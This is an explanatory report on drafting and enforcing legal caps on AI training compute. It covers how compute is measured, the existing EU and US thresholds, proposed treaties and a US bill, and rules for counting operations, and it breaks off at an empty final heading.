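# Legal caps on AI training compute: how to draft, review and enforce a limit on states and companies

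## What a compute cap is and what the law provides today

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. As of December 2026, no state has enacted one, though draft treaties and a bill in the US Congress would impose one. Some laws already in force use an amount of computation to determine which developers must report on their models or test them, but developers who meet these duties may still train a model of any size.

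### Training compute, chips and data centres

A developer trains a language model by having it guess the next word in an enormous body of text and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its guesses, after each batch. The adjustments are made through additions and multiplications, which engineers count as floating-point operations, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it, but no agreed standard exists for calculating that total. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, explains that most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage on general text. The European Union's AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

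FLOP/s measures speed, the number of operations a chip or a group of chips performs each second, whereas training compute is the total number of operations. A limit on the total restricts a training run, while a limit on speed restricts how large a computing cluster anyone may assemble. Papers are careless about how they spell the two units. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses FLOPS for the speed, while *Beyond Training* (2026) uses FLOPs for the total, and a drafter who copies from both may cap the wrong quantity.

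These chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first made for drawing images but also suit the parallel arithmetic of AI. Writers often give the size of a cluster in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that would have the same computing rate. A data centre houses thousands of such chips and supplies them with power, cooling and fast connections. Developers of the largest models prefer to put their chips in one place because the chips exchange results constantly during training.

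### How long a training run takes

The time a run needs follows from four numbers:

time = FLOP / (chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice. They fall short of the peak mainly because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

A limit on total compute determines which training runs are unlawful, but how fast someone could complete one depends on how many chips they can use. An H100 has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s, and 40% is a plausible utilisation, so 10,000 of them perform 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 useful operations a second. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, and a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about nine and a half months. With 100,000 chips at the same utilisation, the 10^25 FLOP run takes about three days.

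Regulators use the same relation in reverse, to work out a total from records of chips and hours. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give it as C = N·L·H·U, where N is the number of chips, L the seconds of use, H the peak speed (989 trillion FLOP/s for an H100) and U the utilisation. The guidelines also allow a second method, which needs no hardware records. For many language models, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens (a token is a word or part of one). For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out the correction, which gives the six. By this method, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

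Neither method is exact. The Commission accepts any estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%, so a run reported at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could actually be 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold. An error of that size hardly matters when crossing the threshold means filing a notice, but it matters a good deal if crossing it is an offence.

### Why regulators look at compute

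Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sets out the usual case for regulating compute. Compute is detectable, because large training runs need physical sites that draw a lot of power; excludable, because governments can restrict who buys advanced chips; and quantifiable. Training data and algorithms have these properties to a lesser degree, since anyone can copy them without a noticeable rise in electricity use. A developer can also estimate a model's training compute before training starts, when no one can confidently predict its abilities.

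Compute is quantifiable, but Ansari points out that the EU and the US have relied on figures that developers report about themselves, and that neither has built an independent technical means of checking them. Detectability is also disputed. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) accepts that nobody can hide the largest data centres from satellites and power-grid monitoring, but examines whether developers could spread a large run across many smaller sites.

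The remaining reason is that compute tracks capability. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as its training compute, data and parameters increase, and they call these regularities scaling laws. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of arithmetic in the models that led to OpenAI's GPT-3. The smaller models scored close to zero, and scores then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, but this objection has limited force for a regulator because complete success is often what matters, as in an attack on a power grid.

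Training compute correlates with capability, but less closely than a drafter would like. In late 2026 OpenAI published figures for how well its models predict text after pre-training alone. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, score nearly the same. He attributes most of the progress between them to post-training, the further training of an existing model, and to the shift to models that reason at length before they answer. OpenAI admits that it used little test data, so the figures may mislead. Specialised models can also be capable with little compute. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took minimal compute compared with a large language model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) weighed problems of this kind and concluded that training compute,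 if lawmakers use it at all, may work best as a cheap first filter for finding developers to examine more closely.

### Caps and triggers

A compute cap forbids training above a stated amount of compute. A trigger threshold allows training above the stated amount but imposes duties such as reporting or testing. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of eight proposals for international agreements, draws the same distinction between "strict" thresholds, which prohibit training, and "regulated" ones, which introduce licensing or monitoring. Only four of the eight proposals give any figures, and their strict limits on total training compute range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Three of those four combine a prohibition threshold with a lower monitoring threshold.

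If a trigger catches a harmless model, its developer loses some time and money on evaluations, whereas a cap prevents the model from being trained at all. A trigger can also be backed by other tests in case it misses a dangerous model, as the EU's is, but a bare cap does not cover any model below the limit. Supporters of a cap often cite the existing thresholds, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* presents building on them as an advantage of its plan. The thresholds are a fair precedent for measuring compute in law but a weak one for prohibiting anything, since much of the legal writing in their favour expressly defends them as filters.

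### The existing triggers in late 2026

The EU has the most developed compute threshold. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51*, consolidated to 27 July 2026 after a round of amendments, keeps that figure, though the Commission can change it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Because developers allocate their chips in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate training compute before the main run begins. They must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

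Two features of the EU rule would have to change if it became a cap. First, a developer may argue that its model, despite the compute used to train it, is not among the most advanced, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply. A cap with that exemption would in effect be a licensing scheme. Second, the duties apply to a "provider", someone who places a model on the EU market. A company could train a very large model solely for internal use without becoming a provider, so a cap has to apply to the training.

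The United States had a federal reporting threshold for training compute for less than fifteen months. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked it in January 2025 through Executive Order 14148. Ansari attributes the revocation to Executive Order 14179, but that later order set the policy against which agencies had to review their actions under Biden's order. Congress has not replaced the threshold. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, wrote on 2 December of "the absence of comprehensive federal legislation". The closest candidate is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the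 Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the bill covers only developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its sponsors are rewriting the part that would displace state law.

For now, the 10^26 threshold appears in state law. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most advanced models, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define the models they cover by 10^26 operations. California's law is in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Utah came close to passing a bill with the same threshold, but the White House called it "unfixable" and it died in the state Senate, according to Broadband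 Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The administration has also set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but no federal statute overrides them so far.

### Where current models stand

*Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (30 October 2026), an article in the Italian weekly Internazionale, gives estimates for OpenAI's main series. The estimates come from outside the company because the large developers do not disclose how they train their models.

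| Model | Year | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 1.8 × 10^19 | No | No |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 5 × 10^21 | No | No |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 2.6 × 10^24 | No | No |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | just under 10^27 | Yes | Yes |

Astra's figure is more than forty times GPT-4's. A run of that size would take nearly eight years on the cluster of 10,000 H100s in the example above. The figure also makes the older literature out of date. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, for example, reported that no known model exceeded 10^26.

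Little public information exists on the training compute of other closed models from 2026. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has released an upper bound but no figures for individual models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company as saying that most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training, and that many used considerably less. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the claim covers only "most" of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest may have used more. Even so, Anthropic says the models it had in mind include some that pushed the frontier of capabilities, and a rule based only on a 10^26 FLOP threshold would not cover them.

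### Legal forms, and what "binding" means

A cap could be a treaty, a statute, an agency rule or a licence condition, and a serious regime would probably need more than one. In a treaty, governments promise one another to keep training under the limit. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes international institutions modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and pairs them with compute-based regulation inside each country. A statute can bar companies outright from training above the limit or require them to get a permit first, as one 2024 US proposal would have done for its upper tier of models.

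An agency rule is quicker to write than a statute but easier to undo. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110, but the order was revoked four months later. A licence condition ties the limit to something the developer already needs. Belfield suggests that access to the newest AI chips could depend on taking part in the oversight scheme, and a government could add a compute limit to those terms.

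A treaty binds a state once the state has consented to it, normally by ratifying it, and the treaty has entered into force. A state that does not join has no obligations under it. If a party violates the treaty, no police force can stop the training run, and an international court can hear the case only if that party has accepted its jurisdiction, so the other parties have to pressure the violator to comply.

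Companies are easier to bind than states, but a treaty alone seldom binds them, because a state must usually turn it into domestic law first. After that, a regulator can fine the company, a court can order it to stop, and officials can withdraw its licence. Companies can also make promises of their own. On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, as NDTV Profit reported that month in *'Robust Internal Control'*. A compute limit in a similar accord would last only as long as the signatories chose to keep it.

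## The treaty drafts and bills that would set a limit

Researchers and campaigners have drafted several treaties that would cap training compute, and two members of the US Congress have introduced a bill that would temporarily stop the largest training runs. Most of these texts pair a compute limit with a direct ban on artificial superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at almost every mental task. Inspectors can measure compute, but it is only a proxy for danger, while a ban on superintelligence addresses the danger directly but would be hard for officials to apply to a particular model.

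### The calls for a treaty in 2023

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, intended as a template for world leaders. Miotti, who worked at the AI company Conjecture at the time, drew on principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Article II sets two compute thresholds. States would prohibit AI systems above the "Moratorium Threshold", which starts at 10^24 FLOP. Above the lower "Danger Threshold", which starts at 10^21 FLOP, developers and users would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments. Both figures were low even in 2023. GPT-2, from 2019, exceeds the lower threshold, and GPT-3.5 exceeds the upper one.

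The prohibition also goes beyond training to cover the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above the Moratorium Threshold, for civilian or military purposes. Article II makes no exception for existing models. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took roughly twenty times the permitted compute, so a state that applied the text as written would have had to take it out of service. A drafter who only wants to stop further scaling should confine the ban to new training runs.

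Article II also bans human-level AI and superintelligence, however little compute they take. Miotti defines human-level AI as AI that performs as well as people at a wide variety of intellectual tasks, but the definition includes no test for whether a model meets it. In practice, the parties would rely mainly on the compute limit, at least until they agreed on such a test.

The treaty commits the parties to negotiate in good faith over an international agency that would verify compliance and adjust the thresholds, but it does not create the agency. Each state would enforce the rules at home, report where its large concentrations of advanced chips are, and rehearse an emergency plan for halting a training run. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year, set up a hotline between leaders, and protect whistleblowers.

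An open letter of October 2023 outlined a similar proposal. It called on governments to agree an international AI treaty with compute thresholds that would fall over time, a joint safety laboratory modelled on CERN (the European physics laboratory), and a commission to monitor compliance. The letter is evidence of support for a cap, but it is little help in drafting one because it gives no figure for the thresholds.

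### Higher limits and chip controls in 2025

Miotti and several co-authors later wrote *A Narrow Path*, a plan for preventing superintelligence for 20 years. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the survey of eight proposals, the April 2025 edition sets the prohibition threshold at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the figure in the 2023 treaty. The survey labels its column for *A Narrow Path* only "Miotti", but "Miotti's threshold" could mean either figure, so anyone who cites it needs to name the text.

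*A Narrow Path* would require licences for activity below its prohibition. Developers would need one for training above 10^25 FLOP, and clusters would need one at a computing speed of 10^17 FLOP/s, the combined peak of about 100 H100s. Developers would also need a licence to modify an existing model in a way that increases what it can do. This last requirement has no compute threshold, so someone has to judge capability before deciding whether the developer needed permission.

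Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that governments should "close the gates" to human-level AI and superintelligence and that developers should build other kinds of AI instead. His prohibition threshold is also 10^27 FLOP, with licensing from 10^25. Both his plan and *A Narrow Path* would require an authority to approve large runs before they start, and both include kill-switches for chips. To find undeclared facilities, *A Narrow Path* includes satellite and aerial surveillance and power monitoring, while *How to Catch a GPU* records no measure in Aguirre's plan for finding hidden chips.

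*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, proposes a lower cap of 10^25 FLOP. It has no lower tier of monitored training runs and focuses mostly on controlling hardware. Governments would cap chip production and restrict exports of AI chips and the equipment for making them. Firmware, the software built into a chip, would stop the chip from working without a licence. Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras would monitor data centres. Like Aguirre's plan, it has no measures in the survey's category for detecting hidden capacity, so it depends on tracking chips well from the start.

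### The two drafts linked to MIRI

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published the most restrictive of that year's proposals, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want to postpone superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which they think could take decades. Their report contains a full draft agreement with commentary, a plan for reaching it in stages and a discussion of how to locate existing chips.

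The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit other states with leverage over AI. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and checks. Scher and colleagues keep the council small because an agreement is easier to change when few parties have to consent. They also argue that neither country could achieve much alone. They estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement might gain a couple of years.

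The agreement would prohibit training runs above a "Strict Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP. Runs between that and a "Monitored Threshold" of 10^22 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Existing models could stay in use. The coalition would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, since better algorithms could make a limit on compute alone ineffective.

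The limit is close to the amount of compute developers had already used to train openly released models. Scher and colleagues estimate about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, so their rule would have prohibited training either one. They concede that the agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, giving up the American lead and risking leaks of sensitive information during inspections, and that the political will for it does not exist.

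The second text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It is easily mistaken for the MIRI agreement and has the same main numbers, but its institutions are different. The treaty itself would establish an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA), with a conference of all parties, an Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat under a Director-General. According to an annotation, this is because AI has no existing agency that could take on the job, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency was more than a decade old when states concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

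The ISIA's council would have 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold seats by right, and the other ten would be elected with regard to geography. Each member would have one vote, and most decisions would need only a majority. Other members could therefore outvote the United States and China, which hold a controlling position under the MIRI report's proposal. That may attract smaller states, but neither power seems likely to accept it for a technology in which it leads.

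The rules for training runs also differ. Under the website draft, a party must report a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before it begins, hand over the training code and give agency staff supervised access to the data. The party may proceed if the agency does not respond within 30 days, though the agency can extend that period. The council can exempt activities such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles by a two-thirds vote, even above 10^24 FLOP.

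One definition in the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft treats any further training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training, which is limited to 10^23 FLOP. Companies could therefore keep running their present models but could not add much to them. Another definition has the parties presume that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and in breach of the limits was aiming for superintelligence. This links the measurable limits to the ban on superintelligence, so inspectors who find an illegal run need not prove what its developer intended to build.

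The website says its drafters are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and it calls many of its numbers guesses. It also says that real governments would probably spread the provisions over several treaties.

### The thresholds side by side

*How to Catch a GPU* compares four of these proposals by their limits on training, post-training and computing speed. The table below adds the 2023 treaty and the website draft.

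| Text | Prohibition threshold for training | Separate limit on post-training | Limit on computing speed | Licensing or monitoring starts at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's draft treaty (2023) | 10^24 FLOP | None | None | 10^21 FLOP |
| *A Narrow Path* (2025) | 10^27 FLOP | None | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP; 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre, *Keep the Future Human* (2025) | 10^27 FLOP | None | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP; 10^18 FLOP/s |
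| Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) | 10^25 FLOP | None | None | No lower tier |
| MIRI report (2025) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | None | 10^22 FLOP; 16 H100s |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft | 10^24 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | None | 10^22 FLOP; more than 16 H100-equivalents |

The prohibition thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand, partly because the drafters disagree about how much compute is dangerous. The texts also count operations differently. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, while the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft uses the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the raw total.

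A limit of 10^27 FLOP would by itself have stopped few models so far. The outside estimate for GPT-6 Astra is just under that figure, so OpenAI could have trained it lawfully, with a licence, under either of the two plans that use 10^27. The two plans differ in their speed limits. *A Narrow Path* sets its limit at 10^19 FLOP/s, the combined peak of about 10,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, those chips perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in a year, so a company with one cluster would need nearly eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher, and a cluster at that limit would finish the same run in about nine and a half months.

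The same arithmetic shows a gap in the MIRI thresholds. A group of 16 H100s, small enough to escape monitoring, would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only about six months to reach 10^23, the limit on post-training, and 18 days to reach 10^22. Someone who already had a capable model could therefore break the post-training limit on unmonitored hardware. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, according to the website's estimate.

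### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The only bill before a legislature that would prohibit large training runs is in the US Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced it on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. They introduced it on 23 September as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House.

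The bill contains a permanent ban and a temporary pause, which depend on different tests. The ban is based on capability. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, describes two kinds of prohibited system. The first can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The second could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. The ban covers developing or deploying either kind, regardless of how much compute it took.

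The sponsors have described the ban's reach inconsistently. Their release introducing the bill, which the Orlando Advocate reposted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. The summary's wording, unlike the release's, would also treat a system that only equals people as superintelligence and put it under the permanent ban. A court would apply the definition in the bill, and a drafter who borrows from the bill should use that definition too.

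Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the bill's pause covers systems trained on more than 10^25 operations. The sponsors' summary refers only to "advanced AI development" and gives no figure, so the number rests on a press account and needs checking against the bill before anyone relies on it. The EU uses the same number as its threshold for systemic risk, but there it triggers additional obligations, whereas in the bill it would cap training compute for as long as the pause lasted.

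The bill caps compute only during the pause. The permanent ban depends on a model's abilities, so the two tests can give opposite results. If a company trained a specialised model with 3 × 10^25 operations, and the model fell far short of human performance outside its field, the pause would stop the project but the permanent ban would not. The company could apply to proceed once the government had its rules in place. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations would escape the pause, but it would be permanently illegal under the summary's definition if it matched people across a broad range of tasks.

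The pause has no fixed end date. It lasts until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence is running and has established safety rules and a model review process. Companies would then need federal authorisation to develop or distribute qualifying advanced models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. How soon this licensing system replaces the cap depends on the executive branch. A president could shorten the pause by having the department issue lenient rules quickly, or prolong it for years by delaying them.

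The department would also monitor the most advanced systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence, but the sponsors' summary includes no requirement that those agreements use a compute limit.

The Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that several employees of AI companies had endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. The newspaper considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Landes reported after the November midterm elections that both versions were still in committee.

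The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs under new bill numbers, and could change the threshold. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that they said it should be a top priority if Democrats won both chambers, and Landes reports that Democrats did. Since the elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, has called for the same combination of a pause, regulation and a permanent ban. Sanders and Casar therefore seem likely to reintroduce the bill, but they have not guaranteed it.

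President Trump could veto the bill. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that his administration would "only encourage superintelligence". Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto.

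## Choosing what to count and where to set the limit

The compute limits in the draft treaties differ by a factor of a thousand. Before picking a number, a drafter has to decide what quantity the law limits and which operations count towards it. Two laws with the same limit can permit very different models if their counting rules differ.

### A total, a speed or a stock of chips

A limit on total training FLOP applies to each model. It covers a large training run even if the developer trains slowly or splits the work across many data centres, and it leaves companies free to own chips and run existing models on them. It does not restrict improvements that need little training compute, such as better algorithms, or how a company uses a model after training.

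A total is also hard to check, because nobody outside a data centre can observe it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe "compute accounting". The data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, inspectors confirm the register is accurate, and the operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult when the suspected violator is a government. One of the checks, rerunning part of the declared work, requires a computing facility that both sides trust.

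A limit on FLOP/s applies to a cluster, so inspectors can check it before training starts by counting the chips and looking up their speed. It doesn't stop a developer from reaching a large total by running a small cluster for a long time, or from splitting a run across several clusters. It also restricts lawful work, because companies use the same clusters to answer users' requests. The very largest data centres hold more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Scher and colleagues. *A Narrow Path* proposes a limit of 10^19 FLOP/s, about 10,000 H100s, which would make the owners of these data centres break them up or switch off most of the chips, even if nobody had ever trained a model there.

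A speed limit also depends on what the law treats as one cluster. U.S. Senate bill S. 5616 defines a "covered data center" as a set of physically co-located machines with a maximum capacity of 10^20 operations. If this means operations per second, it is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. An owner could stay outside the definition by moving half of the machines to another site and connecting the two sites. The MIRI agreement defines a cluster more broadly. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if someone has networked them to work on the same task. Home internet connections are slower than 25 gigabits per second, so the rule should not affect ordinary users.

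A limit on chips per owner would catch a company that scattered its hardware over many small sites, and officials could check it against sales records and serial numbers. But the company that owns the chips may not be the one training models, since a developer can rent all its chips from a cloud provider. A company could also divide its chips among subsidiaries, unless the law adds affiliates' holdings together. The limit should not be a plain count of chips, because the same number of chips would provide more computing power with each faster generation. Counting in H100-equivalents solves this problem, as does using Total Processing Performance (TPP), the measure in US export rules. TPP multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is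 about 15,840.

The most workable design combines the three but prohibits only training above a stated total of compute. It also requires owners to register clusters above a certain size and has officials track chip sales so that they notice new clusters. The MIRI agreement follows this design. It allows large clusters but requires their owners to keep them in declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Inspectors who find an undeclared cluster can then prove a violation by counting chips, even if they cannot reconstruct what the chips were used for.

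### How the limit on runs determines the limit on clusters

If the law registers only large clusters, someone could use a smaller one for a prohibited run. The drafter therefore has to decide how long such a run should take, and the formula for training time then gives the largest cluster that can safely go unregistered:

chips = FLOP limit / (time × peak FLOP/s × utilisation)

At 40% utilisation, the 16 H100s that the MIRI agreement leaves unmonitored would pass the reporting level of 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, but they would need about five years to reach the prohibition threshold of 10^24 FLOP. By then the model would probably be obsolete, and inspectors would have had time to learn of the training run. These are good reasons to tolerate small clusters, especially as registering every cluster of this size in the world would be very expensive.

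Scher and colleagues calculate shorter times, 7.3 days and two years. They assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The number format matters because their agreement counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation towards the limit on a run, but does not raise a chip's rating in H100-equivalents when it switches to 8-bit numbers. A cautious drafter should use Scher and colleagues' assumptions, under which 16 H100s would reach the agreement's 10^23 limit on post-training in about ten weeks.

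The permissible size of an unregistered cluster rises in step with the limit on training. These figures assume 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation:

| Prohibition threshold | H100s that would need five years to reach it | H100s that would need 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 16 | 320 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 160 | 3,200 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 16,000 | 320,000 |

A lower limit is much harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that finding data centres with 10,000 chips is probably fairly easy, but may become quite difficult below 100 chips. *How to Catch a GPU* similarly concludes that the search for hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail as the limit falls.

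The calculation also assumes that small clusters stay separate. Twenty groups of 16 H100s contain 320 chips, which could reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days if they trained together over the internet as efficiently as in one building. In practice they would lose some efficiency, but even at half the speed the run would take only six months. The MIRI agreement treats such groups as one cluster because they work on the same task, but inspectors first have to discover that they are working together. The chips would cost about $10 million at 2025 prices, so sales records may be the best chance of noticing them.

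### Which operations count

The annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act contains the most detailed counting rules. Developers generally count all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, with listed exceptions. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, also recommends counting by default. Developers would count everything that directly updates the deployed model's parameters, unless it met clear criteria for exclusion. Legislators should make counting the default under a cap too, because developers invent new methods faster than legislators can list them. But several of the Commission's exceptions, which are harmless in a reporting rule, would be loopholes in a prohibition.

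**Number precision.** Chips can calculate with longer or shorter numbers, and shorter ones are faster but less exact. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the number length, and the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, recommends the same. The MIRI agreement counts either the raw number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Both methods give the same result for 16-bit and 8-bit training, but a 32-bit operation counts double under the MIRI rule. Converting everything to 16-bit equivalents without the "whichever is higher" provision would be a mistake, because a developer could then double the permitted run by switching to 8-bit numbers.

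Chips also often multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts that step as two operations, in line with most chip specifications. If a law counted it as one, the cap would in effect be twice as high. Suitable wording would be: *Each addition and each multiplication counts as one operation, in any number format, even if a chip performs both in one step.*

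The same definition should refer to operations that the chips actually perform. Some models contain separate sections called experts, and only a few of them process each token. Epoch AI counts only the active experts in such a model. Multiplying all the parameters by six times the number of tokens would overstate the total. The Commission offers that formula only for some "dense" models, in which every parameter is used for every token.

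**Failed and repeated runs.** Developers abandon many runs, and neither the Commission nor the Frontier Model Forum counts them. The Commission's reason is that a failed experiment improves the final model only through what people learn from it. The MIRI agreement applies its limits to each training run, and its definition of a run includes large searches for the best training settings if they update a model's parameters. A cap on models need not be a cap on research, so leaving out real failures is reasonable. But a developer should not be able to decide afterwards that the first half of a successful run was a failure. The law could provide: *An abandoned run does not count if the developer reports it and keeps neither its parameters nor any data it produced. A run that resumes from saved parameters continues the earlier run.*

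Developers also change their plans during training. Both the MIRI agreement and the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft deal with this by having officials approve a set of small changes in advance, which the developer reports when it makes them.

To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum do not count these repeated calculations because they do not make the model more capable. But an inspector who works from chip-hours cannot easily distinguish them from other calculations, so a cap that depends on such checks should count them. This would make the cap slightly stricter but remove a recurring source of disputes.

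**Synthetic data.** Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. Under the EU guidelines, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100. The Commission exempts synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. Under a cap, a company could exploit the exemption by publishing its data before training on it. The MIRI agreement has a larger gap, because it defines a training run as a process that optimises parameters, and writing training data with a finished model does not do that. A cap could close both gaps: *Compute used to generate training data counts, including discarded data, if the developer or anyone acting with it generated the data. Publication does not change this.*

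**Training across several sites.** Counting the total compute for each model already covers a run split across several data centres, provided the law makes clear that location is irrelevant. One sentence would be enough: *Operations count towards a model's total wherever they take place and whoever performs them.* The Commission's formula suits this rule well because developers can calculate the compute for each period and set of chips, then add up the results.

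The European Commission's 30% margin for error in compute estimates is too generous for a limit that carries penalties. A cap could keep the margin but make the developer bear the uncertainty, by requiring the upper end of the estimate to fall below the limit. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP and a 30% margin, the largest run a developer could plan would be about 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Developers would have a reason to keep better records, which would reduce the margin and allow a larger run. The Frontier Model Forum would accept shortcuts in the calculation only if together they change the total by less than 5%, which suggests that its members could estimate more precisely than the EU requires.

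### Models built from earlier models

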